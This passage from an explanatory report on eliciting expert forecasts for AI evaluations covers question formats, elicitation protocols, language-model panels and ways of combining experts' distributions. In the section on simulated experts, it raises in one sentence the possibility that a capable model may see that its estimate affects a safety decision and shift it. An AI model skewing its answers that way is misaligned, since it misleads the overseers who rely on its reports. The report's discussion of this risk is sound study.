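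One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the fixed-probability half, the medians were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. In the fixed-year half, the medians were a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. The time to a 50% chance was therefore twice as long in the fixed-year half.

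Joining the first group's median answers with straight lines allows a rough comparison at the same dates:

| Years after the survey | Fixed-probability half | Fixed-year half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 77% | 50% |

The effect appears throughout the survey, including for much narrower milestones. In the fixed-year half, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do the job of a retail salesperson by 2043. In the fixed-probability half, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

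It isn't clear why the formats differ in this direction. Fixed-probability questions give respondents no way to express the belief that a milestone may never happen. This could explain part of the gap at 90%, but probably not the gap for a job that most respondents expect AI to master within decades. Respondents may also treat the years in fixed-year questions as a hint, as the participants in O'Hagan's census exercise seem to have done with his starting values. The survey wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

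The analysts couldn't simply average the two sets of answers, because one group had given years and the other probabilities. Averaging the years also fails within the fixed-probability group. Respondents could type any number, and a few typed enormous ones, so the mean wait for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was about 457,000 years, compared with a median of 50. The survey's original analysts therefore merged the answers in three steps:

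1. They treated each respondent's three answers as points on a cumulative distribution, whichever format the question had taken.
2. They fitted a curve from the gamma family, a standard family for waiting times, to each respondent's points.
3. They averaged everyone's probabilities at each year.

The merged curve reached 50% in 2047. For comparison, the median answers of the two groups correspond to 2043 and 2063.

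Adamczewski objects to the second step. A gamma curve can pass through only two of the three points, and the fitted curves sometimes missed the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This sometimes improved the fit for individual respondents a lot, but it barely changed the combined result.

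Better curves can't remove the difference between the formats, because it is already in the answers. Merging puts the result between the two groups, but there is no particular reason to expect the truth to lie there, since both formats might produce dates that are too early or too late. Adamczewski still favours merging, because people will quote a single figure anyway and may pick whichever suits them. He concedes that purists might call the experts' opinion undefined or unstable rather than say that the experts disagree. If a belief moves by 20 years when the question changes, the respondent is making up part of the answer on the spot.

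Wording had an even larger effect than format. The survey also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which should happen at about the same time as taking over every task. But the original analysts reported a median year of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The wording of the question therefore probably deserves more of planners' time than the choice between quantiles and bins.

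### Choosing a format for an AI evaluation

None of the general experiments asked about AI evaluations, and the AI Impacts survey asked about milestones that may be decades away. These studies therefore don't show which format will give the most accurate forecast of a benchmark score or an uplift trial. A designer also can't correct for the format by, for example, doubling the waiting times from a fixed-probability question, because nobody knows which group of AI researchers was closer to the truth. The gap between the formats might not even exist for scores, since a score of 80% on next month's test is a much more familiar kind of quantity than the date on which machines surpass all workers.

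She can be more confident about mistakes that come from misunderstanding the task. Experts who build AI benchmarks should understand quantiles better than online workers do, but several of GSK's drug experts also had trouble with them. Software that rejects values in the wrong order takes little effort to add, and so does the question about equally likely ranges, which halved the error in the hardest case Leemann and colleagues tested. If she prefers bins, they should extend well beyond any result an expert might reasonably expect.

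There is also a fairly good case for letting experts name their own range before they assign probabilities. Versions of this method did best in the election experiment, agreed best with households' single predictions of inflation, and were the choice of most of the doctors. These are three different measures, and none of them is accuracy on real forecasts, but the method avoids both the unfamiliar language of quantiles and the influence of the planners' bins. It also makes experts harder to compare, because each expert's probabilities refer to different values and the analyst has to fit a curve first.

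The results of Zhu and colleagues favour quantiles for finding out which panel members forecast well. Quantiles need a quarter as many questions, which is useful because evaluation results arrive slowly. The advantage may be smaller on a panel of specialists, who should make fewer very large errors. The most extreme quantiles in the study were 5% and 95%, so it offers little guidance on how to ask about a 1-in-100 result.

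Everyone should answer in the same format. If virologists answered in quantiles and superforecasters in bins, a gap between the groups might be due entirely to the difference in format. A panel that forecasts one model's results in spring and its successor's in autumn should also use the same format both times. When a single threshold matters most, such as an alarm level of 30%, the designer can ask everyone for quantiles and also for the probability that the result exceeds the threshold. If Forecaster A's quantiles imply a 21% probability but she answers 35%, an interviewer can ask her which she believes.

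A designer with a large panel could also measure the effect of the format. Suppose 100 experts forecast a benchmark score, and she randomly gives half of them quantile questions and the other half bins. If the experts' medians have a standard deviation of about 15 points, the difference between the two groups' average medians will have a standard error of 3 points. She would have a good chance of detecting a format effect of 8 points or more before the evaluation begins. To learn which format is more accurate, she would have to repeat the exercise over dozens of independent evaluations.

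## How are experts prepared and interviewed?

Experts who answer without preparation are likely to give ranges that are too narrow (overconfidence), whatever the format of the question. Their answers will probably also stay too close to the first number they saw or thought of (anchoring). People who run elicitations have written protocols, fixed sequences of steps for preparing and interviewing a panel, largely to counteract these tendencies.

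### Overconfidence and anchoring

In the worst of the experiments that O'Hagan describes, people's 95% ranges contained only 65% of the true values. Much of the psychological research on judging probabilities used students, but many specialists are also poorly calibrated. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports calibration scores for 322 experts who took part in professional studies before 2006. The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for test questions in or near their own fields, and analysts compared these with the true answers. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. It was below 0.05 for 73% of the experts, compared with the roughly 5% expected if all of them were perfectly calibrated. The low scorers were not necessarily all overconfident, since someone whose medians are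 always too high also scores badly.

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring, in which people estimating a number start from one already in their heads and adjust it too little. O'Hagan's census exercise showed this with values that appeared in the questions, but a person's own first answer can have the same effect. In his taxi exercise, some participants first named a time they were 95% confident about, then raised it to get one they were "almost sure" about. The others answered the questions in the reverse order and lowered their first time to get the 95% value. Both groups started from about the same time, so the 95% value depended on which question came first, although the sample was small.

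Many facilitators ask for an expert's limits before her best guess, because a best guess given first can anchor her range. Suppose Forecaster A starts at 16% and moves outwards until the values begin to seem unlikely. She may stop at 10% and 25%. If she starts instead with the results that would astonish her, she may think of a trial in which nobody succeeds and one in which the model is an excellent tutor, and give limits of 0% and 80%.

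Little evidence supports this order. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, found that some guidelines recommend asking for the lower limit, upper limit and median separately, but described the support for such advice as generally anecdotal. The limits can also become anchors. O'Hagan expects their effects on the median to cancel out. But Forecaster A's upper limit is 64 points above her median and her lower limit is only 16 points below it, so together they may well pull her median upwards.

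Anchoring is only one possible cause of narrow ranges. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* also mentions the pressure to look like an expert and the rules of thumb that specialists develop for routine questions. An AI researcher who is used to gains of a few points per model may expect the same from a model that breaks the pattern. Changing the order of the questions won't help with either problem, but having a colleague ask for the expert's reasons might.

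### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, ends with a single distribution that the whole panel has agreed on. A facilitator leads the panel through these steps:

1. The facilitator recruits four to eight experts who are willing to listen to each other, and avoids inviting anyone who would simply defer to another member.
2. The experts review a dossier of evidence, practise on an example and agree on an exact definition of the quantity.
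3. Each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper limit. The facilitator announces the lowest and highest limits on the panel, and everyone may widen their own.
4. Each expert privately gives a median and quartiles, or a median and tertiles.
5. The facilitator reveals all the answers, and the experts discuss why they differ.
6. The group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the individual answers and hearing the discussion.
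7. The facilitator fits a curve to the group's answers, and the experts approve or correct it.

The imaginary observer lets experts agree on a distribution without pretending that they have changed their minds. O'Hagan writes that no group of his has failed to reach agreement this way. That could be a warning sign, because groups that seek consensus tend to become overconfident. In his workshop on long-term illness among elderly people, the group gave a 20% chance to an increase of more than 4% in the rate of illness, although four of the five experts had individually given at least 25%. The facilitator questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but nobody wrote them down, so a reader can't tell whether the discussion justified the lower figure.

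### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, each expert answers alone and gives written reasons. The facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat this until the answers settle, and the analyst then combines the final estimates with a formula. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, developed the method in the 1950s (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one, but a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

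Working remotely also makes it harder to notice that an expert has misunderstood the task. The European Food Safety Authority emailed detailed instructions to the experts in its first Delphi study that used probabilities. Their answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them.

These revisions may not improve accuracy. Bojke and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants learned about a made-up medical problem from simulated data, gave their estimates and then saw summaries of a group's answers. The researchers found no evidence that people who revised their estimates differed in accuracy from those who didn't. In a real panel, though, an expert may learn more from another member's reasons than from a summary of the group's numbers.

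IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a version of Delphi with a conversation in the middle. The experts investigate the question and answer it privately. They then discuss the differences with a facilitator and give a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates. Many IDEA studies use a four-step question:

1. What is the lowest plausible result?
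2. What is the highest plausible result?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the result will be between your lowest and highest values?

Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose Forecaster A answers 6%, 32%, 16% and 70%. To get a 90% range, the usual method multiplies the distance from her best guess to each limit by 90/70:

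16 − 10 × 90/70 ≈ 3 and 16 + 16 × 90/70 ≈ 37.

Her four answers fit the distribution she gave earlier, which puts about 70% of the probability between 6% and 32%. But the conversion puts her 95% quantile at 37%, eight percentage points below the 45% she gave earlier. It widens the interval by a factor of 90/70, or about 1.3, but going from a 70% to a 90% interval takes a factor of about 1.6 even for a normal distribution.

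In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) follow the IDEA protocol to estimate risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval.

| | Sheffield | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How experts exchange views | Open discussion | Anonymous written summaries | Discussion between two private rounds |
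| Who makes the final judgment | The group, for an imaginary observer | Each expert alone | Each expert alone |
| Where the final distribution comes from | A curve fitted to the group's answers | A formula | A formula |

Specialists disagree about which approach is best. Dstl prefers group agreement because experts can share what they know. Bojke and colleagues prefer individual answers, partly because seeking consensus can hide disagreement. O'Hagan thinks nobody can say which protocol is most accurate. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign many experts to protocols, repeat this for many quantities, and then learn the true values, which rarely happens. The true values in AI evaluations are often known within months, so an institute that runs dozens of benchmark tests a year could do much of this experiment as part of its normal work.

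### Preparing a panel for an uplift trial

Suppose planners want to use the Sheffield framework for a repeat of the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, with a newer model and again 77 people in the AI-assisted group. The dossier should contain:

- **The test protocol.** This covers how the evaluators recruit novices, what tasks and deadlines they set, which version of the model they use and what they count as success.
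- **Past results, with the number of participants.** In the first trial, four of 77 people succeeded with AI help and five of 76 without it.
- **Pilot data.** If one of eight pilot participants succeeded, the dossier should also give the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, which runs from 0.3% to 53%.
- **The new model's scores on related benchmarks.** Each score needs a note on the harness, and older models' scores for comparison.
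- **Evidence about how people use the models.** One example is how few participants in the first trial uploaded images.

The dossier is meant to counter another bias, availability, which is the tendency to give more weight to evidence that comes easily to mind. A virologist who has just watched a talented student struggle with cell culture may think of that student before she thinks of the trial. In the Sheffield framework, experts read a draft in advance and can add evidence that the planners missed. But a dossier can also create an anchor. If its first page shows "5.2%" in large type, the experts' answers may cluster around that figure, so presenting several relevant results together is safer.

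Hanea and Nane strongly recommend a dry run, in which one or two domain experts comment on the documents and questions and estimate how long the elicitation will take. A dry run takes little effort and can reveal ambiguous wording, such as when virologists interpret "completed the task" differently.

Training should also teach experts to distinguish uncertainty from variability, which Bojke and colleagues warn they may confuse. For example, a virologist asked to estimate the success rate of a group of novices may give a wide range because she knows that novices vary in skill. But she could be quite sure of the group's overall rate even if their skills vary a lot.

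The experts then answer practice questions to which only the facilitator knows the answers. Some practitioners use unrelated topics, such as the weather, so that people concentrate on expressing uncertainty. Others use questions close to the real subject. For this trial, the facilitator could ask how many people passed a particular stage of an earlier trial, or how an older model scored on a laboratory-troubleshooting test. Hanea and Nane argue that test questions should have exactly the same format as the real ones and require more than memory. The dossier must leave out the answers to the practice questions.

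Practice quickly reveals confusion about the format. In a trial session at Dstl, four analysts estimated the shortest road distance between the Wembley and Old Trafford football stadiums. They generally said they had struggled at first to understand what a quartile was.

Practice questions are less useful for diagnosing overconfidence, because about ten answers can reveal only severe cases. Bojke and colleagues found some literature suggesting that training reduces overconfidence and anchoring, but they call the evidence in health care weak.

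After the private round, the facilitator shows each expert a fitted curve and explains it in numbers of people. Forecaster A's curve gives about a one-in-five chance that 24 or more of the 77 participants will succeed, and about a one-in-twenty chance that 35 or more will. In Dstl's guide, the facilitator then asks why a result that extreme is unlikely. If Forecaster A can easily describe how 35 people might succeed, her curve probably gives too little probability to high results.

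O'Hagan suggests asking the group for probabilities at three values. The facilitator picks a low value where the group will probably see a 20% to 30% chance of a lower result, and a high value where they will probably see a similar chance of a higher one. For the middle value, the chance of a lower result should be around 40% or 60%, because 50% is too easy an answer. In this trial, the values might be 7%, 14% and 24%. The planners should also keep the experts' private answers, since the agreed curve doesn't show how much those answers differed.

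### Domain experts or superforecasters?

Bojke and colleagues recommend choosing people for their knowledge of the subject, because training can teach them to express it as probabilities. Such people are hard to find for AI evaluations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the domain and AI, and that such people are even rarer than domain experts. For example, a virologist may know where novices contaminate their samples but not what a current model can spot in a photograph. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to become more widespread.

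Workshop participants saw superforecasters as a possible partial substitute, but some doubted that general forecasting skill was enough for highly technical questions. But in the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median superforecaster's estimate was much closer than the median virologist's to the success rate of the internet-only group. This is only one question, but it shows that knowing the laboratory work doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how well novices will do it.

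A mixed panel therefore makes sense, especially with a protocol that includes discussion. The virologists can explain the difficult steps, and the superforecasters can ask how often similar projects have succeeded. Everyone should answer privately first, or the superforecasters may defer to the virologists on anything that seems to involve virology.

The developer's own staff probably know the model best, but they have a stake in the result. Bojke and colleagues advise planners to minimise and record conflicts of interest and to include outsiders. O'Hagan suggests that an expert with very fixed opinions could submit them in writing instead of joining the panel. Planners could likewise take written evidence from the developer's staff and include it in the dossier.

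### Replacing the panel with language models

Because experts are scarce, several researchers have tried panels of language models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran a Delphi process entirely with language models to assign probabilities to parts of a safety argument. They wanted a procedure that outsiders could repeat and inspect.

Lorenz and Fritz have tested the idea more thoroughly. For their cybersecurity questions, they gave one language model five personas, including a malware analyst, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert receives the evidence and returns an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. The model also acts as mediator, summarising the answers and arguments anonymously before the next round. The final estimate is usually the mean or median of the panel's last answers.

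The first tests used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results for AI agents (models equipped with tools). The researchers removed one score at a time, showed the panel the remaining scores with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing one. The table gives the average error in percentage points for panels based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

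| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average of the other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Estimated and true scores correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.98), but each panel answered only once, so the results don't show that Delphi feedback helps.

The accuracy depended heavily on knowing the names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the identities of the agents and the benchmark, the average correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Always guessing the average of the other scores also gives a negative correlation, because removing a high score lowers that average. Revealing the agents' names accounted for most of the difference. The panels therefore relied on what the models had learned about those agents or could infer from their names, which may be less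 useful for an unfamiliar system. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Safety planners are usually in that situation, because they want a forecast for the strongest model yet.

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies of human experts, this time with two rounds. One of the studies, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates*, had asked two human panels how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from models of different abilities. The two panels differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from the first human panel by only 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. This shows that a simulated panel can resemble a human one, but nobody knows the true probabilities, so all the panels could be wrong.

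Agreement was worse for distant or open-ended quantities. In a repeat of a 2019 study on melting ice sheets, the human median for sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming was 120 mm, compared with about 65 mm for both simulated panels. For 2300, the two simulated panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

### Are the widths usable?

The widths of the simulated experts' plausible ranges are much less reliable than their central estimates. In the benchmark tests, the ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn that these ranges are not calibrated confidence intervals. A planner who read them as 90% ranges would greatly overestimate how often they contain the true score.

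The paper does describe the estimates as well calibrated, but in a different sense. The researchers grouped similar estimates and checked whether each group's average matched the average true score. A panel that estimates 40% for two agents that score 30% and 50% does perfectly on this measure, even if its ranges were too narrow to include either result.

Planners also cannot use the disagreement within a simulated panel as a substitute. In the repeat of the ransomware study that accompanies the methodology by Murray and colleagues, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by 0.5 points after the mediator's feedback. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before the feedback and 4.4 after it. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert interviewed five times than to a panel of five. Lorenz and Fritz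 recommend looking at the first-round spread and at disagreement between models instead.

Planners could also ignore the stated ranges and build their own from the panel's past errors. If the average error is 5 points and the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range would be the estimate plus or minus about 10 points. But most of these errors come from filling gaps between known scores, so the range should be wider for a model that may be better than all its predecessors.

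Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were divided about simulated experts. Many hoped that simulated experts would ease the shortage of human experts and reduce the cost of consulting them, and participants strongly wanted to find out whether the method works. Some worried that it was new and lacked evidence. Some of the paper's authors have used simulated experts in their own research, but they still call calibration against true outcomes a key unresolved problem.

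Simulated experts also raise a problem of circularity, because a language model estimating how dangerous language models are may make errors related to the properties under test. A more capable model might recognise that its answer will affect a safety decision and shift its estimate. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than an equally accurate simulated one. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining the two, with human experts overseeing the automated estimates. They also rank comparing models as a higher research priority than comparing prompts, which fits the finding that the choice of model mattered more than the persona.

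Simulated experts can be used with little risk to test draft questions, so that planners can fix ambiguities before human experts spend time on them. The ransomware study listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who do pay, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks. Lorenz and Fritz discovered this by reading the simulated experts' written reasons. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median.

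## How are experts' distributions combined, and what does their spread measure?

After a Delphi or IDEA exercise, the analyst has a separate distribution from each expert and needs a formula to combine them into one. The two simplest formulas are both averages, but they can give very different probabilities for extreme results.

Suppose three experts forecast the success rate of the AI-assisted group in an uplift trial, and each belief follows a normal curve. Expert L has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points, Expert M has 20% and 8 points, and Expert H has 40% and 12 points. (Normal curves extend below zero, but even L puts only about 2% of her probability there, so the example ignores this.)

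### Averaging probabilities or averaging values

The analyst can average the experts' probabilities at each value to get a pooled distribution, or mixture. For example, L gives almost no chance to a result above 30%, M gives it 11% and H gives it 80%, so the pooled probability is 30%. The mixture describes the belief of someone who picks one of the three experts at random and trusts her completely.

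Alternatively, the analyst can average the experts' values at each quantile. Their 95% quantiles are 18%, 33% and 60%, so the combined 95% quantile is 37%. The combined distribution's median is the average of the three medians, and its ranges are as wide as the experts' ranges on average. When the experts' distributions are normal, the combined distribution is also normal, with a standard deviation of (5 + 8 + 12)/3 = 8.3 points.

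| | Pooled | Quantile-averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Standard deviation | 15.3 points | 8.3 points |
| 5% quantile | 4% | 10% |
| Median | 20% | 23% |
| 95% quantile | 52% | 37% |
| Chance of a result above 30% | 30% | 21% |
| Chance of a result above 40% | 17% | 2% |

If the developer's alarm level were 40%, H would give a one-in-two chance of reaching it. The pooled distribution would give one in six, a third of her probability, and the quantile average would give about one in 44, less than a twentieth of it.

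### Splitting the variance

The pooled distribution is wide for two reasons: each expert is unsure, and the experts disagree. The law of total variance separates the two. Let expert *i* have mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ*, and let *μ̄* be the average of the means. A value drawn from expert *i*'s distribution has an average square of *σᵢ*² + *μᵢ*². Averaging this over the *n* experts and subtracting *μ̄*² gives the pooled variance, which rearranges to

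(1/*n*) Σ *σᵢ*² + (1/*n*) Σ (*μᵢ* − *μ̄*)².

For the three experts, the first term is (25 + 64 + 144)/3 = 77.7. Their means are 13.3, 3.3 and 16.7 points from 23.3, so the second term is (177.8 + 11.1 + 277.8)/3 = 155.6. The total is 233.2, whose square root is the 15.3 in the table. Within-expert uncertainty accounts for 33% of the variance and between-expert disagreement for 67%.

If a discussion brought the three experts' means together without changing the width of anyone's distribution, the variance of the combined distribution would fall by two-thirds. A high between-expert share is therefore a reason to have the experts talk to each other, or to check whether they understood the question the same way. If the within-expert share is high, the experts mostly agree that the outcome is uncertain, and only new evidence is likely to help.

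The shares have other limitations. They are relative, so a panel with a total spread of one point can have the same split as a panel with a spread of thirty. They also depend on how accurately experts state their own uncertainty. If all three experts were overconfident and should have doubled their standard deviations, the split would reverse to 67% within experts and 33% between them. Because the formula squares distances, one expert can largely determine the split. Without H, the within-expert share would be 64%.

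### How LEAP measures uncertainty

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies this split to LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It sends out five or six questions about once a month, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on them. Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part and can win prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons.

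When the outcome is a quantity, LEAP usually asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The analysts then work in four steps:

1. They discard answers whose quantiles are in the wrong order and move impossible values to the nearest possible one.
2. They fit a curve to each expert's three answers. They choose a beta curve if the outcome has both a lower and an upper limit, and a gamma curve if it has only one.
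3. They average the curves, with weights that make the respondents resemble the people the institute originally set out to survey.
4. They split the variance of this pooled distribution.

The weights correct for some groups of invited experts responding at higher rates than others. 18% of the invited experts worked at leading AI developers, but 8% of the respondents did. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues found that reweighting made little difference to the results.

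Across all questions that let experts express their uncertainty, 49% of the variance was within experts and 51% was between them, but the split varied by question. For the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI, the within-expert share of the variance fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030. Experts were still less sure about 2030. The pooled standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 22 points, and the within-expert part rose from about 4.6 to 16 points. The within-expert share fell because disagreement between experts grew faster than their individual uncertainty.

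Readers also can't tell from a between-expert share what the experts disagree about. LEAP dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. A variance split would have counted those different interpretations as disagreement about schools. Planners can learn more by asking for conditional forecasts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that economic experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress.

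An uplift trial allows the same kind of analysis. Suppose two experts both expect a success rate of 30% if the new model interprets photographs of experiments well, and 10% if it doesn't. One gives an 80% chance that it will and the other gives 20%, so their overall means are 26% and 14%. They disagree only about how well the model will interpret photographs, and a cheap image test could settle most of that disagreement before anyone recruits novices for the trial.

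### Three ranges that are easy to confuse

One LEAP question asked for the highest score any AI model would achieve on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. The median expert's median was 75%. A quarter of the experts gave medians of 60% or less, while 23% expected at least 90%. The public's typical median was lower, at 50%, and their answers show that two quite different ranges can look similar.

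The middle half of the public's medians ran from 35% to 70%. This range measures only how much people disagreed, because it doesn't include how unsure each person was. The second range runs from the median of everyone's 25% quantiles (36%) to the median of everyone's 75% quantiles (65%), and it describes only how unsure a typical person was.

For example, if every expert had given the same answers of 36%, 50% and 65%, the medians would not have varied, but the second range would still have run from 36% to 65%. If each expert had instead been certain of a single score, but they had chosen different scores, the medians could still have run from 35% to 70%, while the second range would have shrunk to a point.

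The pooled range is the middle half of the pooled distribution. It includes both sources of spread, so it is usually wider than either of the other ranges:

| LEAP question | Middle half of the medians | Medians of the 25% and 75% quantiles | Middle half of the pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours with generative AI, 2030 (experts) | 9–30% | 9–28% | 7–35% |
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 (experts) | 10–40% | 8–35% | 7–46% |
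| Sales of new drugs that AI discovered, 2040 (experts) | 10–50% | 10–43% | 8–54% |
| Best FrontierMath score, 2030 (public) | 35–70% | 36–65% | *27–73% (rough estimate)* |

The estimate in the last row treats both kinds of spread as independent bell curves, so their combined width is √(35² + 29²) ≈ 45 points. The same rule gives 28 points for work hours and 40 for driverless cars, close to the actual 27 and 39. For drug sales it gives 52, but the actual figure is 45.

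Of the three ranges, only the pooled one is meant to contain the outcome half the time, and it will do so only if the pooled distribution is well calibrated. Murphy and colleagues warn that the other two are not confidence intervals. Their phrase "the median expert gives a 25% chance" refers to the median of all the experts' answers at one quantile. Different experts may give the median answers at the 25% and 75% quantiles, so possibly no one on the panel holds the "median expert's" beliefs.

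### Is the pooled distribution too wide?

Murphy and colleagues use pooling to describe the panel's views and don't claim that it produces the most accurate forecast. They cite Ranjan and Gneiting, who showed in 2010 that pooling well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. The pooled forecast is typically too wide.

Pooling can overstate uncertainty when experts disagree because they know different things. Suppose a benchmark score is 50% plus an effect of the model plus an effect of the harness, and each effect has a standard deviation of 5 points. One expert knows the model's effect exactly but nothing about the harness, and another knows the harness's effect exactly but nothing about the model. Each gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each is perfectly calibrated. Over many such scores, the pooled variance averages 37.5, equivalent to a standard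 deviation of about 6.1 points. But the average of the experts' means is typically off by only 3.5 points, because each expert supplies information that the other lacks.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, promote quantile averaging as an alternative and report similar problems with pooling. In the example, averaging the quantiles gives a standard deviation of 5 points. That is still too wide, but much closer. The method is also easy to use, because the analyst can average the experts' stated quantiles without fitting any curves. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from many teams, adopted it. (In this example the experts could do better than either formula by talking to each other, since together they know the exact score.)

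### Cooke's reply

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, argues that quantile averaging makes forecasts too narrow. He proves that the variance of the averaged forecast cannot exceed the average of the experts' own variances, which cannot exceed the pooled variance. For L, M and H, these variances are 69, 78 and 233.

The proof also shows that the width of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. Suppose H's mean were 80% instead of 40%, with the same standard deviation. The pooled standard deviation would double to 32 points, but the quantile average's would still be 8.3. Its 90% range would run from 23% to 50%, which excludes all three experts' medians (10%, 20% and 80%). The forecast would be just as confident as before, but centered on values that none of the experts considers likely.

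Cooke compared the methods on 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their fields. He also included his own method, which weights experts by performance. For each method, he tested whether the true answers fell between the combined quantiles as often as they should.

| | Performance-weighted | Pooled with equal weights | Quantile-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
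| Studies that reject accuracy at the 5% level | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| Studies that reject accuracy at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Average informativeness (higher is narrower) | 1.01 | 0.49 | 1.03 |

This is strong evidence that quantile averages were often overconfident, but much weaker evidence that the pooled distributions were the right width, because the test rarely rejects distributions that are too wide. In a study with ten test questions and 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, a combination's 90% ranges could be so wide that they contained all ten answers, with five on each side of the median. Its p-value would be 0.55, far above the 0.05 threshold for rejection. The pooled distributions' low informativeness suggests that some of them were wider than necessary.

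The arguments for averaging quantiles and for pooling distributions start from different assumptions about the experts. Ranjan and Gneiting's result concerns well-calibrated forecasters, but 74% of Cooke's experts failed a calibration test at the 5% level. When experts' ranges are too narrow, averaging their quantiles produces a range that is also too narrow. Pooling adds the disagreement between experts to the spread, which makes up for some of their overconfidence.

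Both methods can offset some overconfidence, because the squared error of the average mean equals the experts' average squared error minus the variance between their means. L, M and H state a typical error of about 8.8 points. If experts like them disagreed this much on many questions, averaging their quantiles would give about the right variance when their real errors were typically 15 points, or 1.7 times what they state. Pooling their distributions would give the right variance when the errors were typically 20 points, or 2.2 times what they state. Both methods give distributions that are too wide when the ratio is below 1.7 and too narrow when it is above 2.2.

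The identity also implies that the experts' average squared error is at least as large as the variance between their means, because a squared error can't be negative. If that variance exceeds their average stated variance, meaning that the between-expert share is above 50%, the experts will have been overconfident on average on that question, whatever the result. This can happen by chance on a single question, but a panel whose share is regularly above 50% is stating ranges that are too narrow. LEAP's overall split of 49% to 51% is right at this limit, which suggests some overconfidence unless the fitted curves understate the experts' tails.

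Cooke found no feature of a study that predicted when quantile averaging would fail. In one study of oil and another of IQ and earnings, the experts' ranges often didn't overlap, and the average informativeness was almost the same (1.25 and 1.29). Yet the quantile average did well in the IQ and earnings study, with an accuracy score of 0.45, and very badly in the oil study, with a score of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The scores differed because of where the true answers fell. The number of experts and the number of test questions also had little relation to the method's accuracy.

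Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for interpolating between two distributions. Suppose a panel forecasts a benchmark score of 40% in 2027, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 80% in 2029, with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the quantiles gives a 2028 forecast of 60%, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. Pooling the distributions would give a standard deviation of 21.5 points, more than twice the figure for 2029. The two distributions describe different dates, so the difference between them isn't disagreement.

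### Averages on scales without an upper limit

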